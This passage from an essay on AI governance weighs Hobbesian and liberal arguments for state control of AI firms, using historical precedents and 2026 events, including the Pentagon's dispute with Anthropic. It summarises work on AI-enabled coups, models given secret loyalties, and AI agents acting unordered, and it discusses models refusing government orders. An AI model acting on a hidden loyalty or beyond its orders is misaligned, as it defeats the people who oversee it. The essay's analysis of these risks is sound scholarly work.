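Parliament first considered a plan that came close to absorbing the East India Company. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed to hand the government of the company's Indian territories to seven commissioners whom Parliament would choose. Opponents feared that whichever party controlled the commissioners would also control the company's jobs and money, and could use them to stay in power at home. George III let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as his enemy, and the Lords rejected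 it.

William Pitt's India Act of 1784 took the milder course. It set up a Board of Control of ministers and other privy councillors, which could read the company's despatches and direct its civil government, armies and revenues. The directors kept the trade and most of the appointments, and the shareholders kept their shares. The question soon arose of who decides what the terms mean. In 1788 the government wanted to station four royal regiments in India at the company's expense, and the directors replied that the Act did not oblige them to pay. Pitt had Parliament pass a second Act declaring that it did. Hobbes thinks such a dispute should end this way, and the state did not have to own anything to settle it.

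The Board's orders often arrived too late to matter because a letter to Calcutta took months. The 1784 Act condemned schemes of conquest in India, but Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, fought Mysore and then the Marathas and greatly enlarged the company's territory before London recalled him in 1805. Ministers had encouraged some of this but learned of the rest only afterward. Crown ownership would not have shortened the delay. An AI regulator faces a similar difficulty if a model can change faster than anyone outside the firm can examine it.

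Parliament ended the company's trade in 1833 and guaranteed its shareholders a dividend of 10.5 per cent out of Indian taxes. The Crown did not take over the government of India until 1858, after the company's Bengal army had rebelled. Ministers had by then held final authority over the company for 74 years.

The soldiers who rebelled had turned on the company itself. They were not fighting for its directors against the Crown, and an army in the Crown's direct pay might have had the same grievances. The rebellion therefore does not clearly prove that the middle position fails in the end, as a supporter of absorption could claim. The Board had solved the problem of a disobedient company, which is different from that of a disobedient army. The distinction matters for AI because a state could have complete control of a firm whose models obey neither the state nor the firm.

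### Uranium and reactors

The United States began with state ownership of atomic energy and later moved towards licences. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members. It gave the commission ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that could produce it.

Even so, contractors ran the plants for the state. General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford, a subsidiary of Union Carbide operated the main plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. When the commission took over from the army at the start of 1947, it inherited roughly 4,000 civilian government workers and 38,000 contractor employees. State ownership determined who could possess a bomb, but the knowledge of how to make one remained largely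 with the contractors' employees.

Congress loosened the arrangement in 1954 with a new Atomic Energy Act, which let companies build and own reactors if the commission licensed them. The government kept title to the fuel and leased it to the companies. A 1964 law let companies own the fuel too, but no law ever allowed private nuclear weapons.

It would be harder to divide AI the same way, with the state owning military systems and licensing the rest, because the atomic division relied on physical differences. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, and a power station's fuel will not explode like a bomb unless it is enriched much further. A general AI model that finds flaws in a company's software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws for an attacker, and anyone who obtains the model's file can copy it. Advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to fissile material, since they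 are scarce and few factories make them. A state that wanted to follow the atomic precedent would probably do better to control chips than to try to separate civil from military models.

### Control without a takeover

"Soft nationalization" is the idea that a government will gain control of AI firms through many separate measures without formally taking them over. Officials could work inside AI firms, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at power stations. The government could require permission for the largest training runs, decide which customers may use a model, or make itself the only distributor. It could also appoint directors and executives, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

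People who expect this path think a full takeover is unlikely because private investors have put more than a trillion dollars into the industry, and some of the leading laboratories are parts of giant companies such as Google, which use the models throughout their other business. They are forecasting this path, not recommending it. The forecast is plausible, but the label covers so much that almost any future would fit it. A duty to report large training runs leaves a firm free to decide what to build. A power to forbid those runs subordinates the firm, and a power to appoint its chief executive comes close to absorbing it, even if the state owns no shares.

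Anton Leicht's *Locked Down* (August 2026) gives a historical reason to expect some form of state control over AI. States first disarmed warlords and aristocrats, and have kept their monopoly on violence by absorbing each new means of violence, including tanks, missiles and supercomputers. The printing press spread because no political structure was strong enough to stop it, but modern states are much stronger. Leicht thinks they have lost control only of technologies that were too hard to contain, such as encryption software. AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centres, vulnerable investment and the government's goodwill. A government could also use AI to protect its control of AI, for instance by monitoring the chip trade to detect anyone who was catching up.

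Leicht thinks the process has started without any statute. Officials tell developers they would like a part in decisions that affect security, and the developers agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. This is awkward for the middle position because the firms obey even though nobody has issued an order that a court could review or a legislature could repeal.

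Leicht accepts something like Hobbes's account of how states behave but draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. He calls his attitude "optimistic fatalism". He believes governments will take control and that the risks justify some of it, so he wants to spread that control. Intelligence agencies would share it with civilian ones, the executive with the legislature, and the government with outside parties. Hobbes could accept much of this. Agencies that act on a sovereign's commission do not divide its sovereignty, any more than two generals do, and neither does an outside auditor who can report but not veto. But Hobbes would object to a president and a legislature that could each block the other with nobody above them to settle the dispute, because that is the mixed government he lists among the diseases of a commonwealth.

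They disagree about whether parties that share control can still act in an emergency. The Board of Control is mild evidence that they can. The directors and the ministers governed India together, and the arrangement lasted because everyone knew who would win a dispute. But the more clearly one party has the last word, the less sharing control protects anyone from that party.

### What a seizure would miss

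A blunter objection to taking over an AI firm is that the government might not gain the ability to build the next model. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who says he spent a few years on the technical side of such a firm, grants that a determined government can rewrite any law that stands in its way. It would then have the chips, the buildings and the model files, but there is no recipe for the next model. Progress depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn from practice and have never written down, such as which surprising results to trust and which experiments to gamble on. This knowledge is spread over a small number of specialists who can change jobs at will. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals with packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, when jhallard wrote in early 2026, had still not regained a place among the leading firms.

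He works through an invented escalation between the government and Anthropic. The government first forces the company to hand over an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within a quarter. The government then gets a newer model that was trained to refuse some military tasks, so it compels the company to train the refusals out. Staff start to work shorter hours and put everything in writing, and three or four senior people leave within a month. Investors begin to price in the risk of further interference, and the company struggles to pay for computing it has already ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

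jhallard acknowledges that this is a thought experiment, but there is some evidence for its central step. When the Crown took over the East India Company's European regiments, many soldiers objected that nobody had asked for their consent, and about 10,000 took their discharge and went home. The Crown still kept India because it could recruit other soldiers. jhallard's objection therefore holds only if AI researchers are much harder to replace than infantrymen, which at present they probably are.

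But the damage in jhallard's story begins with a compulsory order, well before the government owns anything. The story therefore counts against harsh subordination as much as against absorption, and the middle position doesn't avoid the problem. A general rule might work better than an order aimed at one company. If every American firm has to meet the same condition, a researcher who dislikes it gains nothing by moving to an American competitor, though she could still move abroad or leave the field.

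The protection may also be temporary, as jhallard admits, though he says this is in tension with the rest of his essay. AI firms are trying to automate their own research. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research looks more like a defence contractor, which governments have long experience of handling. He thinks the most likely long-term outcome is that the government waits until the people who could walk out no longer matter. So the objection gives a government good reason not to seize AI firms now, but it gives no lasting reason to think they will stay beyond its reach.

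### Shares for the public

In 2026 American politicians talked more about owning part of AI companies than about seizing them, and the model was the government's stake in Intel. CBS News, in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, reports that in August 2025 President Trump called on the chipmaker's chief executive to resign, and within days announced that the company would give the government a stake of about 10 per cent. The price was $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion was grant money already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The Reuters columnist Mike Dolan calculated in *Automatic for the people?* that the stake was worth around $50 billion by June 2026.

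The government's stake of a tenth of Intel has done very well as an investment so far, but it gives the government little formal control. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the government received no seat on Intel's board. The government has more say at US Steel, where it holds a single "golden share" that lets it veto certain corporate decisions.

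Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to take much more, through a one-time tax of 50 per cent on large AI companies, payable in stock, according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Sanders estimates that the resulting fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and would pay out 5 per cent a year. Divided among some 340 million people, that comes to a little over $1,000 each per year, although the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives it as a monthly sum.

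Reason's account of the bill is hostile but gives useful details. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in gross receipts, and the definition of an AI business is broad enough to include Nvidia, Tesla and Dell. If a company later issued more shares, the government would take enough of them to keep its 50 percent stake. Companies would have to split off their AI businesses. Seven commissioners, no more than four of them from one party, would vote the public's shares through representatives on each board. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a release from Sanders's Senate office.

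Half is an odd share to take by Hobbes's standard. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block almost anything but could not pass a measure that all the private owners opposed. In practice, it would often find a few allies among scattered shareholders. But if the two halves disagreed, no one could settle the matter, and the commissioners would not answer to the president or Congress from day to day. A veto may be enough for Sanders's aim of stopping a few billionaires from having all the power, but it would not be enough for a government that needed to give a firm orders.

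By late November, these ideas had not led to a federal stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. Sanders released the text of his bill in June, Roll Call reported in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), but Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and the president could veto it. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Sanders for a meeting and told him that he liked public equity but could not support 50 per cent, the Los Angeles Times reported in *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground* (2026). In July, Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed a 5 per cent stake. Anthropic had held no such talks, according to a source cited by CoinGape. Asked later whether the government might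 buy into the two companies, Trump said "I might".

That month also showed how much a government can do without owning shares. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI firms use, after reports about his private life raised a national security question. The board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump publicly argued for his return, officials spent a weekend giving the directors legal assurances, and on 23 November the board reinstated him. Trump said afterwards, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do" (The Business Times, *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO*, 2026).

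He may have exaggerated. CBS News, in *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, found that the directors had already told the White House privately that they were serious about taking Huang back. The government's opinion was also useful to them. Nvidia's statement, which Mollman (2026) quotes in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, cited official input as the reason it was confident that Huang posed no security risk. This was persuasion rather than command, but it extended to the choice of a chief executive, in which the government had no formal say at Intel even after it became a shareholder.

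### Whether profit helps a government command

A government with a financial interest in a firm has a reason to watch it closely and to keep it alive. Hobbes might have approved, since he thought a ruler's strength consists in the strength of his subjects. The history of the East India Company only partly supports this idea. From 1767 the company paid the British state £400,000 a year, and while the money came in, ministers left the company's government of Bengal largely alone. In 1772 the company nearly went bankrupt. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year, and in the same session passed the first Act that seriously regulated its rule in India. The state gained control when the company needed money from it, much as in jhallard's story of the rescue. But ministers also depended on the company's survival, and they let its needs shape colonial policy. Parliament also passed the Tea Act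 to help the company sell its surplus in America, and colonists in Boston threw the tea into the harbour.

The usual objection today is that a state should not own a firm that it regulates. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the government is meant to be a neutral referee but now has a stake in some of the teams. In Chalfant's *Government stakes in AI* (2026), Senator Angus King asked whether a government would pass a regulation that reduced the profits of a company it partly owned. Senator Tim Kaine worried that rival bidders for defence contracts would expect to lose to a firm the government had invested in. AI companies may welcome a government stake, and Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that they could be looking for insurance against regulation.

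The size of the temptation would depend on the plan. Suppose Sanders's fund existed, and a safety rule cut its value by a tenth by making companies wait longer between models. The fund would lose about $700 billion, and each person's annual payment would eventually fall by about $100. Voters would then see the rule as a cut in their income, which would make it easy for a politician to argue against it.

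A public stake would add to the temptation, but refusing shares would not remove it, because governments already gain from AI companies through taxes, growth and rising share prices. The government had no stake in Nvidia when Trump intervened, but WFTV's *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (2026) lists the falling stock market among his reasons. Trump himself had Nvidia holdings worth at least $12.5 million at the end of 2025, which the White House says outside institutions manage without his involvement. Members of both parties objected that the reinstatement put security at risk.

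State ownership would probably make a government better at ordering a firm to go faster and worse at ordering it to stop. That is a serious fault if the government commands firms mainly to restrain a race. It matters less for a state-owned weapons laboratory that sells nothing, because the state loses no income by closing it for a month. Even there, enthusiasm for the technology can make officials reluctant to restrain it, somewhat as profit would. After 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and license nuclear power, and critics complained for years that it was too gentle with the industry. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A government that wanted both to own AI shares and to regulate AI could divide those jobs in the same way, and Hobbes would have no objection so long as both agencies answered to one sovereign.

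But they would still share a treasury. In chapter 24 Hobbes gives the sovereign control of foreign trade because private merchants, "drawn for gain", might supply an enemy with the means to hurt the commonwealth. In January 2026 the United States adopted a rule allowing it to approve sales of certain AI chips to China case by case, provided that the government received part of the proceeds. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) puts the government's share at an estimated 15 to 20 per cent. The official who decides whether a sale is too dangerous now works for a government that earns money if the sale goes ahead.

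## The liberal fear of a state that commands powerful AI

A government strong enough to command every AI firm could also turn the firms' models on its own people. The best-known objection of this kind to absolute rule comes from John Locke, an English philosopher a generation younger than Hobbes. In *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), Locke mocks the idea that people would guard themselves against polecats and foxes but think it safe "to be devoured by lions" (section 93). The foxes are our neighbours, who might rob or hurt us if there were no government, and the lion is an absolute ruler.

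Locke argues that people leave the state of nature because they want an impartial judge to settle their disputes. An absolute ruler can do that for two of his subjects, but when a subject has a complaint against the ruler, the ruler judges his own case. Locke concludes that the ruler and the subject are still in the state of nature with each other, and the ruler now has an army. In section 137 he adds that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than a person exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 single men. Nobody can be sure that the commander's will is any better than other people's, and his force is 100,000 times greater.

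Locke was mainly answering Robert Filmer, who defended the divine right of kings, and he doesn't name Hobbes in either passage. Hobbes could fairly object to the comparison, because men don't act alone for long. They form gangs that fight each other. He thought the resulting war was worse than anything a ruler would do, but neither he nor Locke measured the two harms.

Both assume that the commander's men will obey him. In the seventeenth century he had to feed and pay them, and could not be sure they would fire on their own neighbours. Locke's lion, the absolute ruler, was therefore weaker in practice than in theory. Liberals today fear that AI would remove this weakness. They worry about an AI-equipped sovereign, a government whose surveillance, administration and force rest largely on advanced AI that it commands.

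### How AI would enlarge the power of a state

The US government generally needs a warrant to tap someone's phone, but it can often buy data about the same person from a commercial vendor. Dean Ball, who was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, described this in a March 2026 interview with Persuasion. On the podcast EconTalk (2026), he gave the example of a weather app that constantly tracks its user's location and makes money by selling that data. An agency can combine such records with satellite images and web histories, and much of national security law doesn't count the analysis of bought data as surveillance.

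The courts have only partly closed this gap. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain long-term location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency later told a senator's office that it did not think the ruling covered data it bought.

Until recently, most people were protected from surveillance because nobody had time to look at their data. Ball points out that paying an analyst to follow him and his family would cost far more than the information is worth. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and nearly 200,000 informers for a population of 16 million, and still could not watch everyone closely. If AI agents can do an analyst's work, an agency with thousands of analysts gains the equivalent of tens of millions. Computing still costs money, so Ball exaggerates when he says the cost of watching one more person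 falls to "effectively zero", but the old protection can disappear without the cost falling that far.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei suggests that a government could probably record conversations on street corners without violating the US Constitution. Nobody could have listened to them all before, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He thinks a government might even be able to list everyone who disagrees with it on some issue, including people who have never said so. Many entries on such a list would be wrong, but the errors would matter much less to a government that wanted to frighten people than to a court.

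A state with a list of dissenters still needs people to arrest them. Amodei writes that this reliance on human helpers limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because there are things most people will refuse to do. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. People can usually obstruct orders in smaller ways too, as when a clerk loses a file or a policeman warns a friend. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that they would leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

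AI systems do not have to be this obedient. Companies already train their models to refuse some requests, and the attack on Hugging Face in July showed that AI agents can also do things nobody ordered. But whoever controls the training decides what a model will refuse, whereas a government has to recruit soldiers who already have consciences.

These two changes would be less frightening if everyone had the same tools. Opposition parties could use AI to expose a plot, and newspapers could use it to find out who was buying location data. Amodei argues that such defences would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's. Like Cotra, he worries that once AI speeds up AI research, the leader may become impossible to catch. A balance of power between countries wouldn't solve the problem either. If several governments had equally strong AI, none could conquer the others, but each could still repress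 its own people, who would have nothing comparable.

The third ingredient, exclusive access, is the furthest from present conditions, since the public can use very capable models. But there are already exceptions. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that Anthropic judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. Holding back a dangerous model may well be prudent, but a government with the authority to order a firm to do so could also keep that model for itself.

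### Coups with fewer helpers

The people who use AI against a population might not be its lawful rulers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize a state, possibly even an established democracy. Past coups needed the help, or at least the inaction, of many soldiers and officials. If AI systems did those jobs, plotters would need to control only those systems.

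The paper considers coups by heads of government who want to escape the limits on their office, by military officers, and by the leaders of AI companies. A head of government might replace officials with AI that is openly loyal to him. A company insider might instead take one of the two routes Cotra describes, by giving the army's models a secret loyalty or by keeping the best models for himself. These scenarios are forecasts, since nobody has carried out such a coup and current AI could not replace an army.

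Hobbes's followers have as much reason to worry about secret loyalties as liberals do. A government that took over an AI firm to secure its weapons would gain nothing if somebody had already corrupted the models. So both sides should want outside experts to examine military models.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want companies and governments to agree that AI must not help with a coup, to train models to follow the law rather than any one person, and to give several independent institutions access to the strongest models. Hobbes would like these safeguards much less, because an army that followed the law against the sovereign's orders would be acting on one of the doctrines he called poisonous.

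### One AI project or several

Hobbes's arguments for undivided sovereignty might seem to favour merging the leading AI companies into one national project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares how a single project and several projects would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project might still compete. But regulation could also slow the companies down, and competition helps safety in some ways, since rivals examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the chips could give the United States a longer lead, and a country with a long lead has time to pause when its AI becomes dangerous. But a merged project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might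 respond by merging its own laboratories. Washington would also find it awkward to pause if it had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

The argument about theft is similarly inconclusive. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, and the government would help defend them. But it would also be a much more valuable target, so China would probably try harder and sooner to steal from it.

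Forethought is more confident that one project would concentrate power. With no competitors, the project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. Fewer independent experts could discover a secret loyalty in its models. The project would also become closely entangled with the government, partly because the president could give one project more attention than he could give each of five. A charter could require the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, but the people in charge could change that charter more easily than a company could stop selling models it depends on to survive.

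Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably be bad, mainly because it could lead to dictatorship, but its researchers say they are very uncertain and call the piece a rough note. I would put more weight than they do on which orders companies can refuse. If five companies must all obey the same presidential order, they are a single centre of power for that order. They would still offer some protection, because five sets of engineers would know about the order and any of them might tell the public.

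### What present-day liberals want instead

Writers who share this fear disagree about how much government they can accept. Ball, among the most reluctant, calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026). He argues that people must tolerate it because every civilisation they can conceive of requires it, but adds that AI may one day do enough of the state's work to make other arrangements possible.

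Ball's case against state command of AI firms starts from property. In *Clawed*, which he wrote for Hyperdimensional after the government's break with Anthropic, he asks readers to imagine the military telling Google to sell it everyone's search history or face ruin. The government would pay, but Google could neither set terms nor walk away, and Ball thinks private property would no longer exist. Hobbes would answer that property never excluded the sovereign. Ball thinks property must exclude the government, because an owner who can't refuse it has only what it chooses to leave him.

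Ball nonetheless concedes a good deal to the other side. He thinks the military probably should not accept policy limits from a supplier, and that a company that cared enough about such limits should have refused to sell anything until Congress made them law. He also thinks Congress now passes so few laws that people use contracts and executive orders instead, so he warns that "democratic" control of AI is not the same as government control. Readers who think elections still work tolerably well will see less of a gap between the two than he does, but even a fairly elected government can act against its voters for years before they can remove it.

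Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street Institute article, cares more about innovation. He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" nationalisation, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He thinks people find out which ideas work when many firms try them in a market, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would have to pick the winners themselves. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

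Thierer also mentions dangers to speech and freedom, but this worry is in tension with his worry that public ownership would make AI worse, because worse AI would also make an AI-equipped sovereign weaker. A liberal who mainly feared tyranny might welcome some stagnation if it affected the government's models as much as everyone else's. But a government that kept mediocre AI for itself and allowed nobody else to have any would be poor at innovation and still very dangerous.

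Amodei is the most willing to arm the state. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether, and would support new civil liberties laws or perhaps a constitutional amendment. He asks for caution with autonomous weapons, and for oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. Excluding uses that make democracies more like autocracies is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but a president and a court could easily disagree about which uses those are.

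Samuel Hammond worried earlier than most that the state could become too weak as well as too strong. In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he reads Hobbes as making a point about spillovers: the more technology empowers individuals, the more ways they have to harm each other, which leads to either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. He draws on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only while state and society are roughly matched in strength. The state becomes despotic if society is too weak, and can't protect anyone if it is too weak itself. Hammond's examples are Switzerland, which is free and very decentralised, and Afghanistan, where the state was so weak that the Taliban could step in to supply order.

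AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Hammond cited research on the United States between 1817 and 1905 finding that the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. AI would also make monitoring far cheaper. But he expected constitutional rights to hold liberal governments back while private companies adopted AI quickly. The Fifth Amendment, for example, protects an accused person from having to incriminate himself, but an employer could secretly run an AI lie detector on a recording of a worker's face. Hammond therefore predicted that liberal governments would weaken relative to the rest of society, and that frightened governments would then be tempted to clamp down.

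Three years later his prediction looks half right. Governments do depend on a few private companies for the best AI, but the United States could still badly damage any of them. The corridor is a useful picture of what liberals want, but not of how to stay inside it. Hobbes would say nobody can, because there is no one to settle quarrels between a state and a society that are evenly matched.

### Hobbes's regress argument

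Hobbes makes a serious argument against trying to limit the sovereign. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan* he writes that a man who thinks sovereign power too great and wants to make it less "must subject himself to the power that can limit it", which means a greater one. He argues in chapter 29 that if laws bind the sovereign, there must be a judge who can punish him for breaking them, which makes the judge the real sovereign. If laws bind the judge too, someone else must be able to punish the judge, and so on without end. Unless the chain stops at someone whom nobody can limit, there is no final authority.

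A liberal who writes excellent rules still has to settle who applies them. Suppose a law requires military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and the president gives an order that may be unlawful. If the president decides whether it is unlawful, the law doesn't limit him. If a court decides, the court commands the army whenever the two disagree. The model might decide instead. On EconTalk, Ball asked listeners to imagine a system cleverer than everyone in the Department of War whose judgement settles what counts as mass surveillance. In that case, either the model or the people who trained it would make the final decision.

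But Hobbes's conclusion doesn't follow. Even if every limited power is limited by some other power, those powers can limit one another. A president can command the army, a legislature can refuse to pay for it, and a court can declare the president's orders void, while the president and the legislature together choose the judges. Each can stop another in some matters, and none is above the rest. Hobbes assumes that one body can limit another only if it is greater overall. Yet if the militia is useless without money, as he says himself, a body that controls the money can limit the commander of the army without having any soldiers.

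The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin tried to defend the idea of a single sovereign by looking for one in the United States. He decided that it was the voters of the states, taken together as one body. This keeps the theory consistent, but Hobbes wanted a sovereign who could settle a dispute before people started fighting, and Austin's sovereign takes years to amend a constitution.

Hobbes can accept that a circle of bodies is logically possible and still deny that it will last. He would say that when two of the bodies disagree about where their powers end, nobody can decide between them and they will fight. This is a claim about how people behave, so we can test it against history.

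In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike, arguing that the army needed steel. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do so. The Court had no soldiers to enforce its ruling against the commander-in-chief, but Truman returned the mills at once, and a strike of more than seven weeks followed. The Court was not supreme either, since Congress could have passed a law allowing the seizure. The president, the Court and Congress all knew which questions each had the right to decide, and that was enough to settle a wartime dispute over industry and national defence.

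The United States also supplies the best evidence for Hobbes. No institution could settle whether a state might leave the Union, and in 1861 the dispute led to civil war. Soon after the war began, the chief justice ruled that the president could not suspend the right of prisoners to challenge their detention, but Lincoln continued to suspend it. So the circle can break, especially when one side thinks the country's survival is at stake. This is worrying because people already describe powerful AI as a matter of survival. But monarchies have had many civil wars too, often over who should rule, and Hobbes lived through one that began under a king who had tried to rule without Parliament.

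The American philosopher Jean Hampton attacked the argument using Hobbes's own theory. In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), she points out that Hobbes lets subjects keep the right to defend their lives, even against the sovereign. Each subject must therefore judge when obedience has become too dangerous. The sovereign stays powerful only while enough people judge that they should obey, so they have in effect lent him their power rather than given it away. That makes him something like an agent they can dismiss, and his judgement is not final.

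In a later essay, *Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1994), Hampton uses a similar idea to explain how constitutions escape the regress. The chain ends in rules about who holds each office and how to remove them, not in a supreme person, and these rules last because enough people go along with them. Hobbes would reply that a crowd can't enforce rules because it can't act as one person. But it doesn't have to do so in every matter. It is enough if most officials and citizens would stop obeying a president who ignored an election or a clear court ruling, and if the president knows this.

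Hampton's account also explains the steel case better than Hobbes's does, because Truman could expect officials to follow the Court if he defied it. But her account depends on rulers needing many people's cooperation, and a sovereign with powerful AI might need very little. Her criticism of Hobbes would then still be correct about every state he knew, but much weaker when applied to the state that liberals now fear.

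### Who restrains a firm with the same power?

Locke's warning about a man who commands 100,000 others applies whether or not he holds public office. If an AI firm had an army of loyal machines, its chief executive would also be one of Locke's lions, and private ownership of the firm would not make him less dangerous. Yascha Mounk raised the difficulty with Ball in the Persuasion interview. He did not want the government to have a tool for mass surveillance, or private individuals to control a technology that might break into nuclear weapons programmes. He said nuclear weapons were a simpler case, because a president can destroy much of the world with them but can't use them to manipulate voters.

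Amodei accepts that companies like his are a danger. He ranks them below the Chinese government, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies have the data centres and the expertise, and some have hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. But they mostly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so many of the steps towards tyranny would be illegal for them or at least look very suspicious. The ranking is sensible for now, though a chief executive may be inclined to put his own industry near the bottom.

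He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders, can control such companies. He suggests that the companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or use their products as propaganda. These are good promises, but Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause, and a firm planning to seize power would presumably drop these too.

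Thierer's answer is competition and general laws. Competition would probably protect no one if one firm gained the runaway lead that Cotra fears, and general laws work only if a government can enforce them against that firm. So the liberals need a state strong enough to inspect an AI company and shut it down. They can still object to state command that has no limits, or that lets the government take for itself the capabilities it denies to others, but not to state command as such.

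At present, companies and governments restrain each other a little. A government can punish a company that breaks the law, and a company can refuse to sell to a government unless the law requires it to. If the two merge, both restraints disappear. This is a better liberal argument against absorption than the argument from property, because it doesn't assume that the owners of AI firms deserve their power or will use it well.

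It does require someone to tell a legitimate order from an abuse. The same official may cite the same threat when ordering a company to stop training a dangerous model and when ordering it to remove a model's objections to spying on citizens. Judges are the obvious choice, and the steel case shows that a president may obey them. But the judges in 1952 did not need to know how to make steel. To find out whether a model had a secret loyalty, a court would need experts independent of both the company and the ministry, and probably a very good AI of its own.

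## How the US government dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

If the case for absorption is right, a state will not tolerate a firm's veto over its armed forces, and it will take what the firm refuses to sell. Liberals would expect officials to punish the refusal and to want AI they could use against their own citizens. Those in the middle would expect the government to try to command the firm without buying it. A government that punishes a refusal partly fits all three expectations, so only the details of what happened in 2026 can help to choose between them.

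### A contract with two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, has had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

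The department did not treat these terms as a danger at the time. Its security agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The American state therefore tolerated a firm's veto for about two years, under presidents of both parties. A supporter of absorption could reply that Claude was not yet important enough to fight over. That is plausible, but the prediction then depends on how badly a state needs the system.

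In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In emails to the department, Amodei gave practical reasons as well as moral ones. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that the law does not yet address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

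Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy was there, and the government does not dispute her account. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to comply. Otherwise he would either declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from every agency, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied in public on 26 February. He agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said his company could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

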